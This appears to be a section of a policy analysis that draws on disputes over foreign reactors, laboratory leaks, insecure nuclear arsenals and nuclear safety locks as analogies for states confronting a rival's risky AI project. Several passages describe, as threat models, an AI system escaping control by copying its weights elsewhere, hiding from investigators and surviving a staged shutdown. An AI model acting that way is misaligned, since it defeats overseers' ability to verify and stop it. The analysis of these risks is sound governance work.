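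In 2017, Lithuania's parliament voted to restrict imports of electricity from unsafe foreign plants and then declared Belarus's Astravets nuclear plant a threat to national security by 104 votes, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Parliament declares Belarus' N-plant a threat to national security*. In 2019, it barred companies from getting licences to import the plant's power. When the first reactor joined the Belarusian grid in 2020, Lithuania stopped commercial flows of electricity from Belarus, as Euroradio's *Lithuania stops purchasing electricity from Belarus* reported.

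Belarus kept running the plant despite the boycott. taz's *Atomkraft in Belarus* (2026) reports that it meets at least 40 per cent of the country's energy needs, although Belarus has few outlets for surplus power. In November 2025, the government decided to build a third reactor. In March 2026, Lithuania called for Belarus to suspend both the plant and its expansion until there was an independent safety assessment, according to Interfax's *Литва потребовала в Совете ЕС по окружающей среде приостановить работу БелАЭС*. Lithuania also prepared for contamination with an exercise 30 kilometres from the reactors, described in Pozirk's *Lithuania holding nuclear safety drill near Belarusian border* (2026).

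A boycott lowers what the owner can earn, which might be enough to change a close decision before construction begins. In the model, B deploys at any risk below 0.50 if success is worth 100, but only below about 0.38 if a boycott reduces that to 60. But Belarus had a $10 billion Russian loan for the plant and could use the electricity at home. Once it had built the reactors, it lost little more by not selling to Lithuania.

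Lithuania's motives were also mixed. L24's *The Seimas calls on the neighbouring states to deny access to electricity* shows that parliament connected the plant with Russian influence over the Baltic states. This gave Lithuania another reason for a boycott, so it is hard to tell how much it would have done out of fear of an accident alone.

### Why these disputes stayed peaceful

Closure depended on what the owner wanted from its neighbours and on how many other governments shared their fear.

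| Reactors | Who shared the fear? | What did the owner want from the worried countries? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Kozloduy 1–4 and Bohunice 1–2 | Most Western governments | EU membership and aid | Closed |
| Chernobyl | Most Western governments | Aid and closer ties | Closed |
| Russia's 15 high-risk reactors | Most Western governments | Aid, but much more than they offered | Kept running, with some repairs |
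| Temelín | Austria, with limited support | EU membership | Opened, with more safety checks |
| Barsebäck | Denmark, and many Swedes | Little | Closed |
| Astravets | Lithuania, with some support | Electricity sales | Opened, without Lithuanian customers |

None of these countries attacked a reactor, but that does not prove that fear of accidents is always a weak motive for force. An attack would have been absurd between countries on good terms and very dangerous between hostile ones. Lithuania, for example, is much weaker than Russia, which has nuclear weapons and is closely allied with Belarus. The table also covers only a few well-known disputes, so it may miss cases in which a government threatened force over an unsafe reactor.

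Cuba's unfinished Juragua plant worried a much stronger neighbour, the United States. GAO's *Concerns About the Nuclear Power Reactors in Cuba* (1992) listed doubts about construction quality, operator training and the oversight of the plant's two Soviet-designed reactors. Congress later provided for withholding aid from countries that supported the project. Its *Withholding of foreign assistance from countries supporting Juragua nuclear plant in Cuba* cites both safety and Cuba's refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the U.S. motive was also mixed. Work had already halted by 1992 and Cuba never finished the reactors, so it is unknown what the United States would have done if they had been about to start.

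An attack on a working reactor can also cause the accident that the attacker fears. Governments with other motives have to consider this risk too. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a suspected weapons programme, it said it had struck before the reactor began operating because a later attack could have spread fallout over Baghdad. Fear of a radioactive release can therefore protect a running reactor, but it also gives an attacker a reason to strike before the reactor starts. The neighbours of Temelín and Astravets did not attack while those plants were under construction, when an attack would have released nothing. This is better evidence of restraint than the survival of Kozloduy or Ignalina, which were already running.

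Data centres lack this protection, because bombing one would not release a radioactive cloud. If B's system had not yet copied itself elsewhere, an attack might even prevent its escape. A would still have to fear retaliation, but not causing the accident itself.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Reactor accidents can be terrible, but the damage is mostly regional and limited. Europe survived Chernobyl, so Austria could accept a disappointing compromise over Temelín without believing that it was risking everyone's lives. A bounded loss of control over AI might also do A only limited damage. But if A feared extinction, it would have much less reason to settle for safety studies and an early-warning system.

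The reactors' owners also had relatively little to lose by closing them. Lithuania gave up electricity and jobs, which others could help to replace, but not a chance to dominate its neighbours. B might see its AI project as the source of its future wealth and military power, in which case a few hundred million euros in compensation would be irrelevant, and even a very large payment might not make up for letting a competitor get ahead. Russia, which took the help and ignored the conditions, is a better guide than Lithuania to how B would respond.

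Experts can inspect a reactor's design, test the metal of its pressure vessel and review how its operators work. Even so, Bulgaria and the G7 disagreed about Kozloduy's unit 1, and the experts at Melk could not settle every question. A and B would probably find it harder to agree about an AI system, because tests may not show how it will behave in use.

It is also easier to verify that a reactor has closed than that an AI system has been shut down. A closed plant stops supplying power, and its owner cannot copy it to another building. B could shut down a data centre in front of foreign inspectors and keep a copy of the model weights somewhere else. To check for copies, A would need continuing access to B's computers, which B might regard as spying.

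The slow pace of these talks may be the hardest thing to reproduce with AI. Kozloduy's units 3 and 4 closed 15 years after the IAEA's warning. Van Oudenaren thinks safety repairs may have helped prevent a second Chernobyl in the meantime, but acknowledges that nobody can prove it. If a recursion lasted only months, A would not have time for a decade of broken promises and renewed talks.

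## How states responded to dangerous foreign laboratories and insecure arsenals

A reactor accident mostly contaminates one region, but a virus that escapes from a laboratory can multiply and reach every country, much as an AI system might copy itself abroad. A thief could also carry a nuclear weapon across a border. Governments have worried about both dangers in other countries. American officials reportedly planned to use force because Pakistan might lose control of its nuclear weapons.

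### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials blamed Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city that they suspected of developing germ weapons in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

The Americans were right about the source. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. They placed 57 in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Livestock died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons organisation Biopreparat,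 told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

Experts still dispute how much anthrax escaped. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who led the study, estimated no more than a gram, which could have come from defensive research. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), American intelligence analysts thought pounds must have escaped, which would point to weapons production.

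The United States responded to the Sverdlovsk outbreak with diplomacy and public accusations. In March 1980, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* found a "high probability" that a weapons programme was still active at the site, although the State Department thought there was inadequate evidence of current production. The American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March, during a meeting of the Convention's members to review it. The Soviet reply, recorded in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), blamed uninspected meat and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to discredit the treaty. The official who delivered it also complained that the ambassador's remarks had reached the press within 24 hours.

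That October, the American secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, asked for talks between technical experts. In *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, he reports telling the Soviet ambassador that the dispute could affect American ratification of SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty. The ambassador replied that they had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and that he saw no use in continuing.

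These documents contain no threat of force and no request that the Soviet Union make its laboratories safer. American officials mainly wanted to know whether Moscow was keeping illegal weapons, and they treated the accident as evidence that it was. Sverdlovsk therefore provides little evidence of how a government behaves when it fears only a rival's carelessness.

The Sverdlovsk anthrax accident offers more evidence about concealment. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented their account of the outbreak in the United States, and Meselson called it "completely plausible". He changed his mind only after his team reached the city in 1992 and saw tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores. By then, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and the region's former party chief, had admitted that the military was responsible.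 Yeltsin also said that Soviet leaders had ordered the production facilities scrapped after the accident, but the work had moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton describe a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which produced anthrax three times as lethal as Sverdlovsk's.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a Soviet foreign ministry draft from January 1990 that proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier claims that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down. Past denials thus made the truth harder to admit. When the official in charge of military industry briefed President Mikhail Gorbachev that May, his account was so selective that Hoffman concludes Soviet officials were lying to their own president. B's laboratories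 might likewise mislead B's leaders, who would then assure A in good faith that their AI was under control.

### The laboratory escapes of SARS

SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people before health authorities contained it in July 2003. The virus then escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

In Singapore, a researcher studying a different virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. The government invited experts from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to join an 11-member inquiry. WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) reports that the inquiry found several bad laboratory practices, and that Singapore published the full findings and temporarily closed the laboratory. *Laboratory-acquired SARS raises worries on biosafety* (Orellana,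 2004) reports that in December 2003 a researcher at a military medical institute in Taiwan caught SARS while testing herbal remedies against the virus.

The Beijing escape was worse. Two graduate students at China's National Institute of Virology fell ill in the spring of 2004, although neither was working with SARS. *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* (Fleck, 2004) reports that nine people were infected and one died, a doctor who had caught the disease from her daughter, one of the students. China closed the institute so that most of its staff could go into quarantine. It also let WHO experts help investigate and published a status report on 1 July, according to Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004).

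China had concealed the first spread of SARS in early 2003, so this openness was not habitual. The governments had good reason to cooperate, since their own citizens were the first in danger and foreign experts could help. Nobody was accusing the laboratories of making weapons, so admitting an accident risked little more than embarrassment. The accidents were also easy to recognise once a hospital had tested a patient.

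### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a large institute that studied bat coronaviruses. WHO estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people. It is still unclear whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or came from a research accident.

*Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an international scientific panel for WHO, found that most of the published evidence supports an animal origin. But the panel couldn't determine when, where or how people first became infected. It had too little information about work in Wuhan's laboratories to confirm or rule out an accident there, and it found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural change. Three panel members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to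 be listed as authors.

According to WHO (2025), China has not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety conditions in its laboratories. WHO's director-general also said that neither the agency nor its panel had seen the intelligence reports they had requested from other governments (CIDRAP, *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*).

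American agencies disagree about how COVID-19 began. *The Lab-Leak Memos* (Hart, 2026), a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes a January 2025 intelligence memo in which the CIA and the Department of Energy lean towards a research-related accident with low confidence, and the FBI does so with moderate confidence. In the same memo, four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council lean towards an animal origin. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) nevertheless presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. US intelligence released more records in June 2026 but had still reached no definitive conclusion, according to *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026).

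Governments pressed China about the origin of COVID-19 without waiting to learn whether it had come from a laboratory. In April 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry, and its prime minister suggested giving health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. China soon imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and later on wine, officially for unrelated reasons. A joint team of foreign and Chinese scientists visited Wuhan in early 2021 and called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but WHO's director-general said the possibility needed further study. That July, China rejected a WHO plan that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

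In 2020, the United States also cancelled a grant that had supported research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and in 2023 it barred the institute from federal funding for ten years after it failed to supply requested records. In May 2020, Senator Lindsey Graham proposed sanctions if China did not cooperate with an investigation, but Congress never passed his bill. The funding ban may have protected American taxpayers from paying for unsafe work, but it removed one of the institute's few reasons to answer American questions.

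These measures all came after the virus had spread and were mostly meant to establish blame and prevent a future outbreak. They don't show what governments would have done if they had suspected the laboratory beforehand.

### Paying to convert Soviet laboratories

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments could go beyond protesting its germ-weapons programme and help eliminate what remained. An American team visited the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in 1995, when it belonged to independent Kazakhstan. Wampler and Blanton give its estimated capacity as 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Kazakhstan did not want the plant, and the United States paid to dismantle it. In 2002, American and Uzbek workers neutralised anthrax that the Soviet military had buried on an island in the Aral Sea.

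A centre in Moscow, funded by the United States, the European Union and Japan among others, also gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research to make them less tempted to sell their skills abroad. Other programmes paid for locks, alarms and safer storage of germs. American auditors warned in 2000 that such grants could help preserve skills that Russia might use for weapons again. Much of the work took place at civilian institutes, while Russia kept its military laboratories closed to foreigners. A could have a similar problem if B showed foreign experts its public AI laboratories but moved its riskiest work to military ones.

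The aid later became a reason for suspicion. In 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme through Ukrainian laboratories that had received American support. The United States and Ukraine denied this, and Russia demanded a formal consultation under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) traces this procedure to the 1980 review conference, which the Sverdlovsk accusations had disrupted. A member sends its request for clarification to one of the treaty's three depositaries, Russia, Britain or the United States, which is awkward if one of them is the accuser or the accused. The 2022 meeting ended without agreement, and the Convention has no inspectorate that could have checked the laboratories.

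### Nuclear weapons after the Soviet breakup

When the Soviet Union ended in December 1991, more than 3,000 of its long-range nuclear warheads were outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. American officials feared theft, smuggling and unauthorised use. During a failed coup that August, the plotters had cut Gorbachev off from the communications he needed to command the arsenal.

In November 1991, Congress authorised up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. No public evidence suggests that the United States planned to seize them by force. In 1994, Kazakhstan let the United States remove about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected site. The last Soviet warheads in other former republics went back to Russia in 1996.

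Force would have been reckless against an arsenal as large as the former Soviet one. It was also unnecessary, because Russia's commanders wanted to keep the weapons out of other hands and the new governments needed foreign money and recognition. Ukraine still hesitated to give up the weapons on its territory and wanted protection in return. It received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, but Russia broke its promises by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. This is a severe example of the commitment problem, and a government asked to give up an AI system for similar assurances would probably remember it.

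### American planning for Pakistan's arsenal

American concern about the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons is the closest historical match for the fear that a rival's AI will escape human control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that militants, disloyal officers or coup leaders might get hold of a weapon. Pakistan's government was an ally, and the United States was paying to help it protect the weapons.

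Very little of the American planning for Pakistan's nuclear arsenal is public. At a Senate hearing in January 2005, John Kerry asked Condoleezza Rice, who was about to become secretary of state, what would happen to the weapons if radicals overthrew Pakistan's president. She answered that the government had noted the problem and was prepared to try to deal with it, but she would not discuss details in public. In April 2009, President Obama said he was confident that the arsenal would stay out of militant hands, partly because Pakistan's army understood the danger. He declined to say whether American forces could secure it in the worst case. Intelligence budget files leaked by Edward Snowden, which The Washington Post described in 2013, show intense American surveillance of the arsenal, but neither the files nor the public statements prove that there was a plan to seize it.

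Journalists relying largely on unnamed officials have reported American preparations to guard or seize Pakistan's nuclear weapons in a crisis. Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker in 2009 that the two countries were negotiating to let American units help guard the weapons, which both governments denied. In 2011, NBC News reported that the United States had plans to seize the weapons if it thought they were about to fall into the wrong hands, and The Atlantic reported that special forces had trained for such missions. These reports are plausible, since armed forces prepare for many emergencies, but they do not show that the United States had decided to attack.

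Some of the planners apparently had doubts. In 2007, The Washington Post quoted a participant in an American war game who said that the players had found no acceptable way to secure the weapons by force. They had also concluded that even studying an intervention could make matters worse by damaging relations with Pakistan. Arithmetic supports the first conclusion. If a raiding force had an independent 99 per cent chance of securing each of 100 warheads, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of securing them all. Failure would leave some warheads unsecured in a country that the United States had just attacked.

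Pakistan feared that its nuclear arsenal would be attacked or seized. The Washington Post reported in November 2001 that Pakistan's army had begun moving nuclear weapons components to new secret sites within two days of the September attacks, for fear of strikes on its nuclear facilities. In May 2011, American commandos entered Pakistan without permission and killed Osama bin Laden. The Atlantic later reported that Pakistan was moving nuclear weapons more often and hiding them from the Americans, sometimes by driving them through ordinary traffic in lightly guarded vans. Pakistan's government rejected the report and announced around the same time that it was training 8,000 more people to protect the arsenal. Former president Pervez Musharraf told NBC that an American attempt to seize the weapons would mean all-out war.

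If the claims about the vans are true, Pakistan's fear of an American raid made its weapons easier to steal, which was what the Americans had feared. However, Pakistan also had to hide its weapons from India, and it would have moved some of them even if it had fully trusted the United States.

### How suspicion leads to concealment

Concealment preceded foreign pressure in some cases and may have resulted from it in another. The Soviet Union concealed its germ-weapons programme because it was illegal, long before the Americans asked about Sverdlovsk. China withheld information about COVID-19 before anyone had proposed sanctions. In both disputes, later accusations made openness riskier, because any document a government released might help its accusers. In Pakistan, fear of an American raid may have directly caused new concealment.

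Accusations can also make a government's refusal of an inspection weaker evidence that it is hiding an accident. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign laboratory has had a serious accident. A government with an accident to hide would refuse an inspection 95 per cent of the time, and one with nothing to hide would refuse 30 per cent of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of an accident to 26 per cent. But if the inspection comes with threats of sanctions, a blameless government might refuse 80 per cent of the time, out of pride or fear of spies. A refusal would then raise the chance to only about 12 per cent.

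If A threatened to attack B over a failed safety test, A could likewise learn little from B's silence, and B might even stop testing.

### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Reach of the harm | Visibility to outsiders | Speed | Did the owner share the fear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Up to 50 km | Poor; proof took over a decade | Release within a day, deaths over weeks | Partly, but it also feared exposure |
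| SARS escapes | Potentially worldwide | Good, once patients were tested | Weeks | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Worldwide | Disease visible, origin still disputed | Worldwide within months | Yes about the disease; it rejects the accusation of a leak |
| Soviet arsenals | Wherever a thief took a weapon | Partial, with growing access | Months to years | Largely |
| Pakistan's arsenal | Wherever a thief took a weapon | Poor | Perhaps hours in a coup | Yes about theft, but it also feared seizure |
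| B's AI project | Possibly worldwide | Poor | Unknown; copying could take minutes or hours | B may think the risk is small |

AI is most like the SARS and COVID-19 viruses in how far the harm could spread. The SARS escapes were contained partly because people usually became visibly ill before they infected many others, so hospitals could isolate patients and trace their contacts. An escaped AI system might show no signs of its escape until it had many copies, and unlike a virus, it could hide from investigators on purpose. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is closer to an AI failure that does great damage around one data centre without spreading further.

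Sverdlovsk and COVID-19 are better guides to how much A could learn about B's system. In both cases, outsiders knew that people had died but could not agree on the cause. A would have even less evidence, because it would be judging B's system before any harm had occurred. Twelve years of argument over Sverdlovsk delayed justice for the victims but did not let the anthrax spread further, whereas the same delay after an AI escape could leave the system running.

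The breakup of the Soviet arsenal was slow enough for governments to negotiate, pass budgets and send engineers. A coup in Pakistan might have left the United States only hours or days to act, which helps explain why it would plan in advance to use force. If B's system could copy itself within an hour, even a rehearsed raid on the data centre might come too late.

Pakistan's leaders agreed with the Americans that nobody should steal a warhead, and disagreed mainly about whether American troops could be trusted near one. A rival may not accept that its AI is dangerous at all, so a state that fears the AI would have a harder time persuading the rival to accept help. A warhead also stays in place unless someone moves it, so better guards could make Pakistan's weapons safer. Better guards would protect the state from its rival's AI only if they could also stop the system from escaping by itself.

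## What happened when nuclear rivals shared safety technology

In the early 1960s, American engineers built a lock to stop the officers who hold a nuclear warhead from using it without permission. Guards can prevent theft but not this kind of misuse. The American government told the Soviet Union about the lock. Later American governments helped Russia secure its weapons and materials, refused China's request for information about the locks, and paid to protect Pakistan's arsenal, though Pakistan told them little about it.

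### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) blocks a nuclear weapon's arming or firing system until someone enters the right code. A crew can guard the weapon, maintain it and load it onto an aircraft, but can't set off a nuclear explosion until a higher authority sends the code. The earliest versions were little more than mechanical combination locks. Engineers later put electronic devices deep inside the weapon, and some recent versions encrypt information the weapon needs to detonate properly. One designer described bypassing such a lock as extremely difficult.

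A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief with unlimited attempts would eventually find it. Later American locks use six or twelve digits and stop working after a limited number of wrong guesses. If a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses, the thief's chance of finding the code would be 1 in 100,000.

The United States first wanted PALs because it sometimes had only nominal control over the nuclear weapons it had stationed at allied bases in Europe. At a German airfield, the physicist Harold Agnew asked a lone 18-year-old American sentry how he would stop a pilot from taking off with armed nuclear weapons. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in Europe.

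A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could destroy an American city and start a war that neither government wanted. A lock that prevented unauthorized launches would protect Americans as well as Russians, so the United States had a selfish reason to want its enemy to have one.

American commanders were less enthusiastic because they feared that a lock might fail in wartime. According to the nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair, the air force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The air force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a missile, which does not directly contradict Blair's account. The navy finished fitting PALs only in the mid-1990s.

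### What the Soviet Union learned

In December 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton discussed the locks in a public speech that Soviet officials could read. American scientists reportedly also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings on arms control. In 1971 the United States reportedly offered the Soviet Union the technology itself. That September, the two governments each promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, but only as each thought necessary.

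It is hard to tell how much difference the disclosures made. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), dates comparable Soviet devices to the end of the 1960s, which would fit the Soviet Union having followed the American example. But it also had its own reasons to adopt them. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes strict central control from the beginning. For the first decade, the nuclear industry assembled and stored the weapons and released them to the armed forces only when necessary. Early ballistic missiles stood on duty without their warheads.

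This changed in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union deployed missiles in silos and gave crews armed weapons. Engineers then designed a new command system meant to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig says only that the Soviet locks came "much later" than the late 1950s. American advice may have given Soviet engineers the idea or helped them win an argument with their own generals, but they might have built the locks anyway.

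A PAL also protects only against people who don't have the code, so it can stop a rebellious missile crew but not a rebellious high command that has the codes. *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported a belief that the plotters of the failed Soviet coup in August 1991 had held all the launch codes. *Strategic Command and Control*, from the Federation of American Scientists, states that Russia's General Staff has direct access to the codes and could launch missiles without political approval.

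This technology also cannot stop a leader from ordering a launch by mistake. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported several American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, but Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely even without him. Soviet procedure was to wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering retaliation.

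### Why some safety technology is harder to share

In an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Ding examines when a state will help a rival make its nuclear weapons and materials safer. The United States has helped in some cases and refused in others, so a shared interest in avoiding accidents can't fully explain these decisions. Ding compares American efforts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed.

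His answer depends on the technology. A government can share a general idea, such as putting a coded switch in a weapon's arming circuit, in a speech or conversation. A more complex device depends on details of the weapon around it and on skills that engineers learn by working together. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the findings, sharing complex technology takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

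This would explain why the United States could tell the Soviet Union about PALs within months of the Cuban missile crisis, when the two governments hardly trusted each other. It also implies that better locks are harder to share. The electronic PALs of the 1990s were much more secure than the combination locks of 1960, but explaining them would have revealed more about the warheads that contained them.

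Engineers can sometimes help another country without handing over a design. In the early 1970s, French scientists described their work on PALs to American colleagues, who told them when they were on the wrong track. This "negative guidance" still required the French to reveal a good deal about their own weapons. France was an American ally, and a rival might have refused to reveal so much.

A few cases can't show how much trust matters compared with money, law or the urgency of the danger. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from the PAL case, also concludes that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

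### Russia after the Cold War

American and Soviet weapons scientists worked together before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out methods of verifying a treaty. When Russia needed help three years later, some of the people involved already knew each other.

Congress authorised $400 million in 1991 to start the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and the programme received several hundred million dollars in most later years. By 2013, it had helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy hundreds of missiles and silos. From 1994, a separate American programme paid for better protection and record-keeping at sites that held nuclear material.

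The United States also agreed to buy reactor fuel made from 500 tons of Russian highly enriched uranium, enough for thousands of warheads. This was a commercial deal outside the Nunn-Lugar programme, and it started slowly. *Radiological and Nuclear Security in A Global Context* (2010) quotes a 2003 complaint by the Pugwash Council that less than 150 tons had arrived after almost ten years. Russia completed the deliveries in 2013.

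Western aid was only part of the reason the arsenal stayed safe. Soviet and then Russian forces brought thousands of shorter-range weapons home from Eastern Europe and the other former Soviet republics, and Podvig writes that they did most of this before any Western assistance arrived. They apparently had no accidents, although he allows that some incidents may have gone unreported.

Cooperation also depended on wider relations between the two countries. Russia let the original Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint security work at the end of 2014, after it seized Crimea. The equipment stayed in Russia, but American experts could do much less to check whether anyone was maintaining it.

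### China's request

China asked the United States for information about PALs in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would reveal too much about American weapon designs. The refusal fits Ding's theory because PALs had become more complex, even though relations with China were better than relations with the Soviet Union had been in 1962. Sharing the information also had less potential benefit, because China was thought to keep most of its warheads apart from their missiles, which made an unauthorised launch less likely.

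Chinese scientists were interested in more than locks. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and civil nuclear safety that was "eager to learn". Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, took part in some of the exchanges. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on protecting nuclear materials, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment for this in Beijing. The following year, a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratories stopped cooperating.

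The two countries later cooperated on less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and included protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. In 2016, the governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation in this field. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but they were not negotiating for their governments.

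### Pakistan and the fear of a kill switch

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tried to repeat the Nunn-Lugar programme in Pakistan. Most public details come from a *New York Times* investigation of November 2007. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) puts the cost at almost $100 million over six years, while the Stimson Center, a US think tank, gives a total of more than $100 million. Either figure is about 1 per cent of the roughly $10 billion in known American aid that the NZ Herald mentions.

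The money paid for helicopters, night-vision equipment and training in the United States. It was also financing a training centre in Pakistan, which, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, was due to open in 2007 but was still under construction that November.

The Bush administration also considered sharing PALs with Pakistan, whose arsenal was among those that worried Washington most, but decided that the law did not allow it. A legal analysis concluded that giving Pakistan's weapons programme even protective equipment would violate American and international law, the NZ Herald reported. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to help any country build nuclear weapons if that country had not tested one before 1967, and Pakistan first did so in 1998.

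Pakistan might have refused American locks for its nuclear weapons anyway. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes the *Times* report that Pakistani officials suspected the locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons. They had reason to worry even if no American had thought of such a switch, because Pakistan built its arsenal to deter India, and a weapon that a foreign government might disable during a war would be a poor deterrent. Pakistan is believed to have developed its own version of the locks instead.

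Pakistan was also reluctant to reveal important details of its arsenal, and the *Times* reported a debate over whether this reluctance had made American help less effective. Knowing where the weapons were might have helped the Americans protect them, but it might also have helped the Americans seize them. The head of Pakistan's nuclear security effort, Khalid Kidwai, later acknowledged "international" help while assuring Washington that the weapons were safe.

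### Objections to helping a rival

Safer weapons can encourage a government to deploy more of them. This happened in Europe, where PALs let the United States spread its weapons among more bases without giving up control. If a lock cuts each weapon's chance of unauthorised use by 90 per cent, a government would have to deploy ten times as many weapons to bring the total risk back to its old level, but if the lock only halves the chance, twice as many would be enough. The objection is therefore strongest when a lock is mediocre and commanders trust it too much.

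Fear that designs would leak determined the outcome in the Chinese case. That fear was reasonable for electronic PALs, which are built into the warhead, but not for help such as fences and guard training, which reveal little about how a bomb works. The United States could share these with little risk, but they protect mainly against thieves and would not stop an officer who already had access to a weapon.

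Safety aid may also suggest that the recipient is entitled to its weapons. This objection was stronger in Pakistan's case than in the Soviet Union's, because nobody expected the Soviet Union to give up its arsenal if it was denied locks for its weapons. Other governments might conclude from aid to Pakistan that they too could test a bomb and then get American help to secure it. The United States avoided setting that precedent by withholding PALs from Pakistan, but this did not reduce Pakistan's arsenal. Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, thought preventing unauthorised use mattered most, whichever country had the weapons.

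### Did sharing make an attack less likely?

The Soviet case can't show that sharing PALs removed a reason to attack. By 1962 the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which gave the United States a much stronger reason not to attack than any PAL could. If the disclosures achieved anything, they made an accidental war less likely. The United States also didn't attack China, which received no American PALs.

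Pakistan is a better test, because in 2011, after a decade of American assistance, journalists were still reporting American plans to seize its weapons. The aid may have made theft, and therefore the use of those plans, less likely, but it evidently didn't persuade the planners to stop. They could not confirm how well Pakistan was protecting weapons that it kept hidden from them.

In the earlier model, if A has no share in B's gains and an attack would stop B for good, A attacks when it puts the accident risk above 0.20. Suppose a lock cuts the risk from 0.3 to 0.1. If A thinks there is an even chance that B has installed it, A's estimate falls to 0.2, which leaves A undecided. An installed lock protects A regardless of what A believes, but it weakens A's motive for attacking only to the extent that A believes B has installed it.

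The Soviet Union missed a chance to offer that kind of reassurance. Podvig reports that it never tried to explain to the United States the basic principles of its command system, including its practice of waiting for confirmation before retaliating. He adds that the Americans might not have believed the explanation. They doubted the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first and thought it was building the means to strike first.

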